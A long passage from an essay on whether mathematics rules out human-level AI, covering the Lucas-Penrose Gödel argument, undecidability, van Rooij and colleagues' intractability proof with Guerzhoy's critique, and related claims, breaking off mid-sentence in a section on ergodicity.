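Even if physics permits a machine as capable as a brain, mathematics might rule out a computer program that does what people do. Mathematicians have proved that no program can do certain tasks, however fast the computer. If human thought included such a task, no program could match it. The best-known argument that human thought does include one uses a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel announced in 1930, and people still rely on this argument. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay on the philosophy website Against Professional Philosophy, lists it first among the challenges to the theory that the mind is a computer.

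### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements taken as given, and rules for deriving further statements from them. An algorithm must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether each step follows the rules, so checking a proof requires no insight. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1.

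Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to every consistent formal system that includes the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. For any such system S, he showed how to construct a statement G, now called its Gödel sentence, that amounts to "S does not prove G". Strictly speaking, G is about whole numbers, because Gödel had found a way to represent statements and proofs as numbers. In outline, the reasoning is:

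1. Suppose S proves G. Then S could also check that proof and prove "S proves G", which contradicts G. So S would be inconsistent.
2. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove G.
3. That is exactly what G claims. So if S is consistent, G is true and S cannot prove it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that another system can prove G, if only by taking it as an axiom. The common belief that the theorem puts some truths beyond all proof is therefore mistaken. Goodstein's theorem, about certain sequences of whole numbers, is a less artificial example. The standard axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove it, but Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 with stronger methods.

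Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### From Gödel's theorem to the human mind

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Their versions differ, but the core is the same:

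1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine cannot produce the Gödel sentence G of that system.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So a person can do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same is true of every other machine, so no machine can do everything a human mind can.

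An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Adding a rule that generates an endless series of Gödel sentences doesn't help either, because the enlarged system still has a finite description and therefore another Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent proposes a machine and he finds a truth it can't produce. He accepts that this weakness may be trivial and doesn't claim that minds are better than machines overall, but he argues that even a trivial difference shows that the two are not the same.

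Even if Lucas is right, people might still build AGI, but it could not be a computer running a program. Lucas accepted that people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though not all of it at once. He also considered Turing's suggestion that machines might change in kind once they became complex enough. If a very complicated system of valves and relays could answer the Gödel question, Lucas would say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in his sense. Anyone who defines AGI by performance would call that system an AGI.

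### Who knows that the system is consistent?

Most critics reject the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* S is consistent, G is true, and a machine can prove this conditional too. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the proof of the second theorem essentially involves formalising a proof of "if S is consistent, then G" within S. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that S is consistent.

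The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is now the standard reply, and there is wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, shows how much mathematical ability the argument attributes to people. Suppose we add the conjecture to the standard axioms of arithmetic. If it is false, ordinary arithmetic can verify a counterexample, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, and the standard axioms are true as well, the system is consistent. Anyone who could tell whether this system is consistent could therefore settle the conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to do for more than 250 years. A person who could recognise the consistency of every consistent system could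 settle a huge number of such problems.

Even experts can misjudge systems they designed themselves. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested to Kurt Gödel that Gödel's incompleteness theorem would not apply to a logical system Church had devised. The logicians Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved that system inconsistent.

Putnam suggested to Lucas that humans might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem would not apply. Lucas replied that our inconsistencies are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would affirm anything. He also thought that we have good informal reasons to believe we are consistent, and that we have to assume it in order to think.

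The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out several replies. We may have to assume that we are consistent and still be wrong. Our beliefs might contain a contradiction so deep that we never infer anything from it, or we might reason by a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Lucas's appeal to informal reasons also weakens his argument, because a machine can use informal reasons too. A program could come to rely on a system because years of work have turned up no contradiction, and then accept its Gödel sentence as very probably true, on much the same evidence that people have.

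The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that nobody can construct a Gödel sentence without knowing exactly which system it is for. The system that describes a human mind, if there is one, may be far too complicated for anyone to understand. Benacerraf concluded that he might well be a Turing machine (the standard idealised computer) without being able to find out which one. Lucas answered that computers and other mathematicians could help construct the sentence. They might, but they would still have to establish that the system is consistent.

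### Turing's answer and Penrose's second attempt

Turing (1950) had discussed the "mathematical objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, eleven years before Lucas's paper. He accepted that every machine gives a wrong answer, or none, to some questions, but replied that people often make mistakes too. He also argued that a person who finds one machine's error has won only a "petty triumph" over that machine, not over all machines at once, since another may answer correctly.

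Lucas thought this objection was irrelevant, because to show that a mind is not a machine, he only had to refute whichever machine his opponent proposed as a model of it. That is a fair reply if the question is whether some machine is identical to a mind, but it matters much less for AGI, because a system can match human ability without having the same limitations. An AI that could not prove its own Gödel sentence but did everything else as well as a mathematician would satisfy any definition of AGI now in use.

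People may have blind spots of the same kind. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can assert it consistently. Few people would conclude from this that Lucas was less intelligent than everyone else.

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to avoid the problem of consistency. He supposes that a mathematician is equivalent to a formal system F and is certain that her mathematical reasoning never leads to a falsehood. She can then reason that if she is F, everything F proves is true. The same holds for F′, which is F with the added axiom "I am F". She can therefore conclude that if she is F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, even though it is supposed to prove everything she can conclude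 from the assumption that she is F. Penrose infers that she is not F.

Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from the mathematician's certainty that her reasoning is sound, and that this certainty leads to one even without the assumption that she is a machine. A mathematician who accepts that she might be wrong avoids the contradiction, and so does a computer that allows for errors in its own reasoning.

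### What undecidability limits

Gödel's theorem is closely related to results showing that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

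Another example is Diophantine equations, where the task is to find whole-number solutions. No algorithm can determine for every such equation whether it has a solution, but many cases are easy. A schoolchild can see, and a computer can prove, that 6x + 9y = 5 has no solution, because 3 always divides the left side but does not divide 5.

People have no known method for solving all of these equations either. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or some Diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable, even for us. He believed that the mind surpasses machines, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer. But he recognised that this was a philosophical opinion and that his theorems were compatible with both alternatives.

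A program that is allowed to make mistakes can also do better than these results might suggest. Given a Diophantine equation, it could start by answering that there is no solution, then try one set of whole numbers after another and correct itself if it finds a solution. Its final answer would always be right, but this doesn't solve the undecidable problem, because no program can determine in every case whether a "no solution" answer is final.

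This program is also a problem for Lucas, because it lacks the weakness on which he relied. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine still follows rules, so it must have a Gödel sentence too. But Gödel's theorem requires axioms that an algorithm can list, and no algorithm can list the guesses that the program will never have to withdraw. Every Gödel sentence is equivalent to a claim that some Diophantine equation has no solution, so the program ends up accepting the true Gödel sentence of every consistent system. It still misses more complicated truths.

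Undecidability would rule out AGI only if people could succeed at something that no program can do. But human performance is finite. A person who answered one question a second for 80 years would answer about 2.5 billion. For any finite list of questions, some program gives all the right answers, even if it only looks them up in a table. Lucas replied to a critic who made a similar point that the issue is what a person could do, not what she actually will do. That distinction may matter to a theory of the mind, but any test of AGI also has to be finite. The table would be useless to an engineer and doesn't show that AGI is feasible, but it does show that a theorem about infinitely many cases cannot by itself exclude human-level performance on the finitely many cases people will ever face.

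(The proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues that human-like AI is out of reach is about intractability, not undecidability.)

### The infinite choice barrier

Schlereth (2025) claims to have proved mathematically that AGI is impossible. He defines AGI as an algorithmic system that can perform all cognitive tasks at or above human level, which is close to the ordinary definition. His central claim, the "infinite choice barrier", concerns an infinite range X of problems. Let π(x) be the answer that a program gives to problem x, and let Φ(x) be the best possible answer. For every ε > 0, he claims, there is a problem x such that

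Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) ≥ ε,

where the loss measures how far the program's answer is from the best one.

The formula doesn't match the definition of AGI, because it compares a system with perfect answers to every problem in an infinite set, while AGI only has to do as well as people do. Even if the argument were sound, it would not make human-level AGI any less possible, and the same is true of the objection to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence.

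The proof has a more basic fault. It relies on Rice's theorem, which is about properties of what programs do, such as "prints 42 whatever the input". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. Programs that always print 42 are still very easy to write. Schlereth argues that being nearly optimal on every problem is a property of this kind, that Rice's theorem therefore makes it undecidable, and that no program can have it. But Rice's theorem applies only if at least one program does have the property, so if he is right to apply the theorem, his conclusion is false.

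He also argues that a computer can't invent a new concept because it has a finite set of symbols and can't produce one outside that set. On his view, an AI that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at the idea that time is relative. This argument uses "symbol" in two senses. If symbols are letters or digits, the premise is true but the conclusion doesn't follow, since people write down new concepts in old letters. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible strings of 100 characters, and some of them explain that time depends on the motion of the observer. If symbols are concepts, the premise needs an argument, because a program can define a new concept by combining old ones. Finding the right combination may be extremely hard, but that is a different obstacle from having a finite set of symbols.

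Schlereth argues that inference breaks down in situations where extreme outcomes are fairly common, such as starting a company. The claim is that entropy (a measure of uncertainty) becomes infinite when the probability of an outcome of size x falls off as x^(−α), with α no greater than 1. If that formula gives the probability density, the probabilities add up to infinity instead of 1, so there is no distribution to reason about. If it gives the chance of an outcome larger than x, the distribution exists, but its entropy can be finite. For example, if that chance is 1/x for every x above 1, the average outcome is infinite, but the entropy is exactly 2 in natural units, and a program can still use the fact that half of all outcomes are below 2. Any mathematical limit on inference here would also apply to people who start companies, since they face the same odds.

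Schlereth's list of papers includes a 2026 version of his work written in Coq, software that checks proofs. Coq can confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumptions in the file, but not that those assumptions describe AGI or human beings, which is where the argument most needs support. Schlereth also holds that people can decide questions whose answers no algorithm can compute, but accepts that they may decide wrongly. A program can also answer such questions if wrong answers are allowed, for example by giving its best guess after a minute.

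### Is "AGI" undefined?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses some of the same theorems to reach a different conclusion. He argues that strong claims about AGI are not false but undefined unless they specify what the system has to do and with what resources. Instead of "A is an AGI", he writes

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

where T is a family of tasks, μ says how often each task comes up, Π measures performance, and B is a budget of computation, memory, time and other resources. One of his requirements is breadth. For a task drawn at random according to μ, the probability that the system performs well enough must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate we are willing to tolerate. Other requirements cover learning, robustness, the use of tools and obedience to constraints.

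The main point is sound, since the same system may pass when most of the tasks are office work and fail when most of them are nursing. Majumdar also points out that if "any task" literally means every task, it includes undecidable problems, so no algorithm can succeed at every task. A claim that AGI is possible therefore has to be about a narrower range of tasks.

Two of his stronger results don't hold as stated. He says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI, but his proof covers only changes larger than δ. Suppose δ is 5% and the system fails on 1% of tasks. If 2% of the mix is replaced by tasks it always fails, its failure rate rises to about 3%, and it still qualifies. The replaced share would have to exceed 4%. A human would also stop qualifying if enough of the tasks were ones that people can't do.

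Majumdar also argues that no algorithm, including one run by the AI itself, can correctly determine for every system whether it is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which is about programs that may run for any length of time, but his systems have a fixed budget. In principle, someone could run such a system on every input short enough for it to read within that budget and record what it does. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, though it would take absurdly long. In practice, engineers would test the system on a sample of tasks. If it succeeds on all 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the mix, they can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of the mix. This is a statistical estimate, not a proof, but people accept such estimates for drugs and aircraft parts.

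Even if both results were correct, they would not show that AGI is impossible. To apply Rice's theorem, Majumdar has to assume that at least one system within the budget satisfies his definition. He tries to prove that nobody could reliably recognise every such system, which could be true even if many existed.

He also calls AGI timelines "category errors", because they predict the date of an event that nobody has defined. That is a reasonable complaint about Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived, but much less fair to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which defined its milestone in detail. The survey didn't specify exactly how to weight the tasks, so people could still dispute borderline cases, but its respondents knew roughly what they were forecasting. A forecaster can give that milestone its own eventual probability q, which may be lower than her q for a system that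 only matches a well-educated adult.

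## Is learning human-like intelligence from data too hard for any computer?

Many problems have a program that would solve them, but only after running for longer than the age of the universe. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that creating human-like AI is one of these problems. They argue that even if a suitable program exists, nobody could find it in a realistic time. This differs from calling the problem undecidable, which would mean that no program could solve it in every case, however long it ran.

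### How the work grows

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Sorting is tractable. Plus Magazine's *What's your problem* explains that a simple method needs at most ½n(n − 1) comparisons to put n numbers in order.

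Suppose we want to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same total. For 3, 5 and 8 this is easy, because 3 + 5 = 8. For longer lists we could try every division, but a list of n numbers has 2^(n−1) of them, so each extra number doubles the work. The table is based on a computer that tries a billion divisions a second.

| Numbers in the list | Comparisons needed to sort them, at most | Ways to divide them into two groups | Time to try every division |
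|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 512 | under a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 435 | about 540 million | half a second |
| 60 | 1,770 | about 6 × 10^17 | 18 years |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 6 × 10^29 | 20 trillion years |

Cleverer methods exist, but nobody has found one that is fast on every list. We can, however, quickly check a proposed division by adding up the two groups. Roughly speaking, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dividing a list evenly is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved this.

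Researchers usually show that a new problem is NP-hard by reduction, which means turning every case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one. For example, a factory manager with two machines may want to know whether a set of jobs can finish by a deadline. We can take any list of numbers, treat them as job lengths in minutes, and set the deadline at half the total. The jobs can then finish on time exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. A fast scheduling method would therefore also tell us whether any list can be split this way, so scheduling is NP-hard too.

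A particular factory's schedule can still be easy to find. If the factory has an even number of one-hour jobs, the manager gives half of them to each machine. The reduction works only because the general scheduling problem allows jobs of any length. The main objection to van Rooij and colleagues' proof is that it treats human behaviour like the general problem, when human behaviour may be more like one factory's problem.

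### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect as many examples as necessary of what people do in different situations, free of errors and bias, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so at least one suitable program exists. If the task is too hard even for Ingenia, it is also too hard for real engineers, whose data are much worse.

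The formal version of the task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

- Each situation s is a string of n binary digits, so n measures how complex situations can be. Each behaviour is also a binary string.
- D is the distribution from which Ingenia draws pairs of situations and behaviours.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s.
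- K is the length of the longest program that Ingenia has room to store.

Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn at random. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, so A has to beat chance by a margin of ε(n). Ingenia need only find such a program with a probability of at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

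This standard is very low. Suppose that n is 100, that there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and that people might show ten of them in any given situation. A behaviour chosen at random would then be human-like 1% of the time. If ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n, the program only has to be human-like in 2% of situations, and Ingenia only has to find such a program in one attempt out of a hundred. Van Rooij and colleagues chose a low standard deliberately, because if even this task is intractable, matching human behaviour more closely must be at least as hard.

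### The proof

The known hard problem in their reduction is called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive examples that each pair a string x of n binary digits with a single digit y, and we also receive a size limit k. Someone promises us that one of two cases holds:

- *Perfect:* an efficient program no longer than k always predicts y correctly from x.
- *Chance:* no program that short predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

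If n is 100 and c is one half, the limit in the chance case is about 50.1%. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. A short program that predicts y perfectly may exist but be extremely hard to find, and the data may look random until we find it.

The proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable then goes as follows:

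1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to M. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Test the program that M produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program does clearly better than chance, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

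In the perfect case, a good program exists, so each run of M finds one with probability at least δ(n). Even if δ(n) is only 1%, 500 runs have an over 99% chance of finding at least one. In the chance case, no good program exists. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and almost always correctly. Hirahara's result seems to rule that out, so no fast method M exists.

Because the procedure relies on random samples and can occasionally be wrong, the proof must assume that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, even randomised ones. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is at least as strong as the more familiar conjecture that P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved either, but most experts believe both, so a critic who had to deny them would be in a weak position.

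Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI created in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it, such as language or perception. They call today's systems "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They argue that building a mind piece by piece won't help, because anyone who could quickly make and join the pieces would have a fast method for building the whole.

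### Any distribution, or the human one?

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied within two months in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. His main objection is that D means two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the engineer's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. But in step 2 of the proof, M receives examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which needn't resemble human behaviour. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail completely on those examples, in which case the proof would reach no contradiction.

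The proof does work if M has to learn from every possible distribution. But then, as Guerzhoy points out, it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. An engineer who wants to build AGI doesn't need a method that can learn everything, because human behaviour and the situations people encounter are highly structured. Photographs contain objects made of parts, for instance, and someone playing chess normally chooses a legal move. In the factory analogy, van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no fast method can schedule every possible set of jobs, but they haven't shown that this factory's jobs are difficult to schedule.

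Guerzhoy also tests the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image recognition. If we replace "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet", every step of the proof stays the same, so it would show that no computer can feasibly learn to label these photographs even slightly better than chance. But a neural network had already learned to do so in 2012. Since the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ImageNet, we can't rely on it for AGI.

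The standard in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem requires a system to do only a little better than chance, and chance is tiny when the possible behaviours are whole sentences. If people might reply "I don't know" in 1% of situations, a program that always gives that reply does far better than random strings of letters and satisfies the formula. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even this low standard, and they cite evidence such as image classifiers making mistakes no human would make. But the formal task looks trivial for real human behaviour, and all the difficulty in the proof comes from distributions that don't describe people.

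Van Rooij and colleagues could set a stricter standard and require a program that behaves like a person nearly all the time. That task may well be intractable, but to show this they would need a new proof about the distribution of human behavior. Guerzhoy thinks such a proof is conceivable and describes the obstacles it would have to overcome.

Mathematicians can't prove anything about the distribution of human behaviour until someone defines it exactly, and nobody has. One could instead argue that some part of human behaviour is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, including ones whose rules are almost impossible to infer from their results. But most people have to write down the intermediate steps of a long algorithm, and the rule is much easier to learn if the training data include those steps. If the data leave them out, the task may be impossible simply because necessary information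 is missing. For example, neither a human nor a computer can learn to predict messages encrypted with a random secret key that appears nowhere in the data.

The remaining difficulty concerns inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. A suitable bias lets a method learn a particular kind of pattern quickly. Convolutional neural networks, for example, look for the same small features in every part of an image, which suits photographs. A proof that no computer can learn human-like behaviour would have to rule out every bias that might suit it. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a suitable bias for AGI, but he knows of no proof that we can't. He also doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is feasible.

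Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to this criticism. Guerzhoy has since changed "Intractable" in his title to "Impossible". According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, van Rooij and her colleagues described the theorem in an earlier talk as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design, so this wording leaves more room for them to succeed than the paper's conclusions do.

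Van Rooij and Guest still defend the broader conclusion. In 2026 they published a paper warning psychologists not to use AI in place of human thinking. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* says research based on AI models "will never be an adequate substitute for understanding and replicating human thought". Their warning may be good advice even if the theorem doesn't support it, because a system can be very capable and still be a poor model of how people think.

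### Hard in the worst case and easy in practice

Even a correct proof that learning human-like intelligence from data is NP-hard would not show that it is too hard for any computer. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if most of the cases people care about are easy.

The problem of dividing a list evenly is a good example. Suppose we have 100 whole numbers, none larger than 1,000. We can record the totals that groups of the numbers add up to, instead of trying all 6 × 10^29 divisions. We start with a total of 0, then take the numbers one at a time, add each to every total already recorded, and write down any new totals. If half of the overall sum appears, the list divides evenly. Half the sum is at most 50,000, so we never need to record more than about 50,000 totals. Going through all the numbers takes about five million additions, which a laptop can do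 in a fraction of a second. The difficult lists contain numbers with dozens of digits, which can produce far too many totals to record.

Engineers who check computer chip designs often have to solve satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is NP-hard, but programs routinely solve very large cases that come from real chips, because those cases have structure the programs can use.

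Nobody knows how far this gap extends. *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland* (Nanashima, 2023) studies learning in several possible worlds that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. In one, Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, and nobody has ruled out that we live in that world.

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem already includes one kind of average, since Ingenia's program may fail in most situations. But that average covers only situations from a single distribution, while the theorem concerns the worst case across all distributions, and human behaviour is just one of these.

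We also can't tell from NP-hardness how large a problem has to be before it becomes impractical. If the best method for a problem of size n takes 1.001^n steps, the number of steps grows exponentially, but it is still only about 22,000 when n is 10,000. When n is 100,000, it exceeds 10^43. Van Rooij and colleagues say that the task may be practical for trivially simple situations but will need astronomical resources at human levels of complexity. Their theorem doesn't establish where the boundary lies. To find it, they would need a formula for the actual running time and a value of n for situations of human complexity.

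### Would the proof rule out evolution and children?

The theorem is consistent with evolution having produced human minds, because it concerns fast methods and evolution was slow. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about proteins, which are chains of molecules that fold into particular shapes. Natural proteins fold reliably, even though standard mathematical versions of the folding problem are NP-hard. The post argues that evolution, rather than being a fast algorithm, was an enormous parallel search that lasted billions of years and kept a subset of chains that happened to fold. We can't infer from these survivors that folding is easy in general.

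That is right, but an engineer who cares about natural proteins doesn't need folding to be easy in general. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from known protein structures to predict the structures of many others accurately. The post is more useful as a warning against the opposite mistake of assuming that a computer can learn human behaviour quickly because that behaviour has structure. Likewise, the fact that natural proteins fold didn't prove that a computer could quickly predict how, and it took AlphaFold's results to show this.

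Evolution also had an easier task than Ingenia because it didn't have to match a target chosen in advance. Whatever species it had produced, that species' behaviour would have counted as typical. AGI designers have some of the same freedom, because a system can match human ability without behaving like a human. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It plays far better than people do, but it imitates them poorly because it often chooses moves that they wouldn't. A proof about imitating human behaviour therefore wouldn't rule out AGI defined by performance.

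Children are harder to reconcile with the theorem. A child watches the people around her, hears a limited amount of speech, and within a few years behaves in human-like ways far more often than chance. She couldn't do this if learning human-like behaviour from examples were intractable for every possible learner.

The natural answer is that evolution gave children brains suited to learning what humans learn, so they don't face the general problem of learning from any distribution. This explains how children can learn despite the theorem, but anyone who gives this answer also accepts Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias. If a brain with the right bias can learn human behaviour in a few years, a computer with a similar bias might do so too. The difficulty is then finding such a bias, and the theorem doesn't show how hard that is.

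Learning human-like intelligence from data may be very hard. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that all human thinking may be tractable once the mind exists, and they place the difficulty in constructing it. They also mention that complexity theory can test claims about what could have evolved. No theorem shows that engineers have to repeat a search as long as evolution's to find the right starting point, though someone might argue that they do.

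### What a language model can do by itself

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, apply complexity theory to the narrower question of what a large language model can do once trained, rather than whether anyone could train a human-like system. They argue that such models can't carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity and can't check whether someone else has carried them out correctly. The argument also covers agents, which use a language model to take actions with little or no supervision.

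A language model produces text in small units called tokens. The amount of arithmetic it does for each token depends on the size of the model and the length of the text so far, not on how hard the question is. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token does roughly two trillion operations per token. If a question takes at least 10^15 operations to answer reliably, that model can't answer it reliably in one token, however good its training was.

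Checking an answer can take as much work as finding it. A model can easily check a proposed way of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. But if another system claims that no such division exists, there may be no quick way to confirm it.

This is a sound reason not to trust a language model's immediate answer to a question that needs a lot of computation, but it is a much weaker argument against AGI. A model can write out intermediate steps, and each additional token lets it do more arithmetic. It can also write a program and run it on an ordinary computer. For the list of 100 numbers, the model would only need to write a few lines of code, and the computer would do the five million additions. The limit applies to the language model alone, not to a system that combines it with other components.

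Some tasks would still be out of reach for any computer, but people can't do those either. People also depend on added components, such as the pencil and paper that nearly all of us need to multiply two twenty-digit numbers, and nobody takes this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

### Four obstacles together

In a 2026 paper on the research archive Zenodo, Solomon Shalom Lijo agrees that the debate over van Rooij and colleagues' theorem has reached an impasse. He thinks the trouble is that critics of AGI usually rely on a single obstacle, which a single reply can answer. He proposes a "compound infeasibility" thesis based on four obstacles:

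- the energy and computation that present methods need
- the long development of a human child, and the culture that people accumulate over generations
- the ability to apply knowledge of causes, gained through a body, to new situations
- the lack of any general specification of what it would mean to exceed human intelligence.

Lijo doesn't think any of these four obstacles is fatal alone. He claims that any plausible way of reducing one makes new demands on at least one of the others, so solving each separately wouldn't solve all four together. For example, a designer might try to make up for a machine's lack of a body with huge numbers of simulated experiences, but this would increase the computation required.

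Lijo's conclusion is more modest than van Rooij and colleagues'. He argues that current machine learning methods won't produce a system that matches and exceeds human general intelligence in less than ten years, but he says explicitly that he isn't claiming such a system is impossible in principle. His thesis is mostly a reason to expect AGI later, so someone could accept all of it and still put q, the probability that AGI is eventually built, close to 1.

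Whether the four obstacles are worse in combination depends on how they are related. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being overcome within ten years. If they are independent, the chance of overcoming all four is 0.7^4, or about 24%. If progress on one makes the others harder, as Lijo believes, the chance is lower. But some advances could help with several at once. A method that learned as much as a child does from as few examples would need less data and computation, and it might also adapt better to new situations. If the obstacles tended to be overcome together, the chance could be close to 70%. Lijo has a plausible account of how solutions might conflict, but he would need to show that they nearly always do.

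Lijo's last obstacle, the lack of a general specification for exceeding human intelligence, also has little bearing on AGI as most people define it. A system can match human ability without exceeding it, and Lijo accepts that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is a substantial advance in specifying what matching means. The obstacle is more relevant to superintelligence.

Lijo supports the thesis with evidence from 2024 to 2026, including tests of how well models learn from small amounts of text and solve unfamiliar puzzles. Results like these can change within months, but he says what would count against him. He names three conditions that would refute the thesis:

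- a system learns from few enough examples to pass a set threshold
- a system passes a set threshold for transferring what it knows to new tasks without retraining
- someone specifies what exceeding human general intelligence means and builds a system that does it.

He argues that until one of these happens, those who call AGI inevitable bear the burden of proof. They do, but a forecaster who thinks AGI is merely likely isn't claiming that it is inevitable.

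## Can a machine reproduce abilities that depend on bodies and unspoken knowledge?

People do many things well without being able to explain how, such as calming an upset child or noticing that a joke has gone wrong. Several critics of AI think such abilities depend on a living body, or on knowledge that nobody can write down, and that machines will therefore never have them. Landgrebe and Smith make a mathematical version of this argument when they claim that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain.

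### The complex-systems argument

Landgrebe and Smith set out this view in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), and defended it again in October 2026. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means that what happens in one history need not match the average over all possible histories.
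3. A machine that learns from data can rely on what it has learned only if future cases come from the same distribution as past ones.
4. In a non-ergodic process they don't, so nobody can learn an adequate model of human intelligence from data.
5. Nobody can write such a model by hand either, because no mathematics describes complex systems well enough.
6. A computer can only run models, so no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

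"Complex" has a special meaning here. A conversation between two friends is complex because each remark can change what the next one means. Landgrebe and Smith would call a computer chip with billions of transistors a "logic system" because, although it is complicated, engineers can predict its behaviour from explicit equations. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems, and living things have all of them. Complex systems are non-ergodic, they gain and lose parts, their parts can change roles, and several physical forces act on them at once. They draw energy from outside, have shifting boundaries with their surroundings, and can turn tiny differences into large ones.

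### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a fair die is an example. One person who rolls it 10,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 10,000 people who roll it once each. For a quantity X that varies over time, ergodicity requires that

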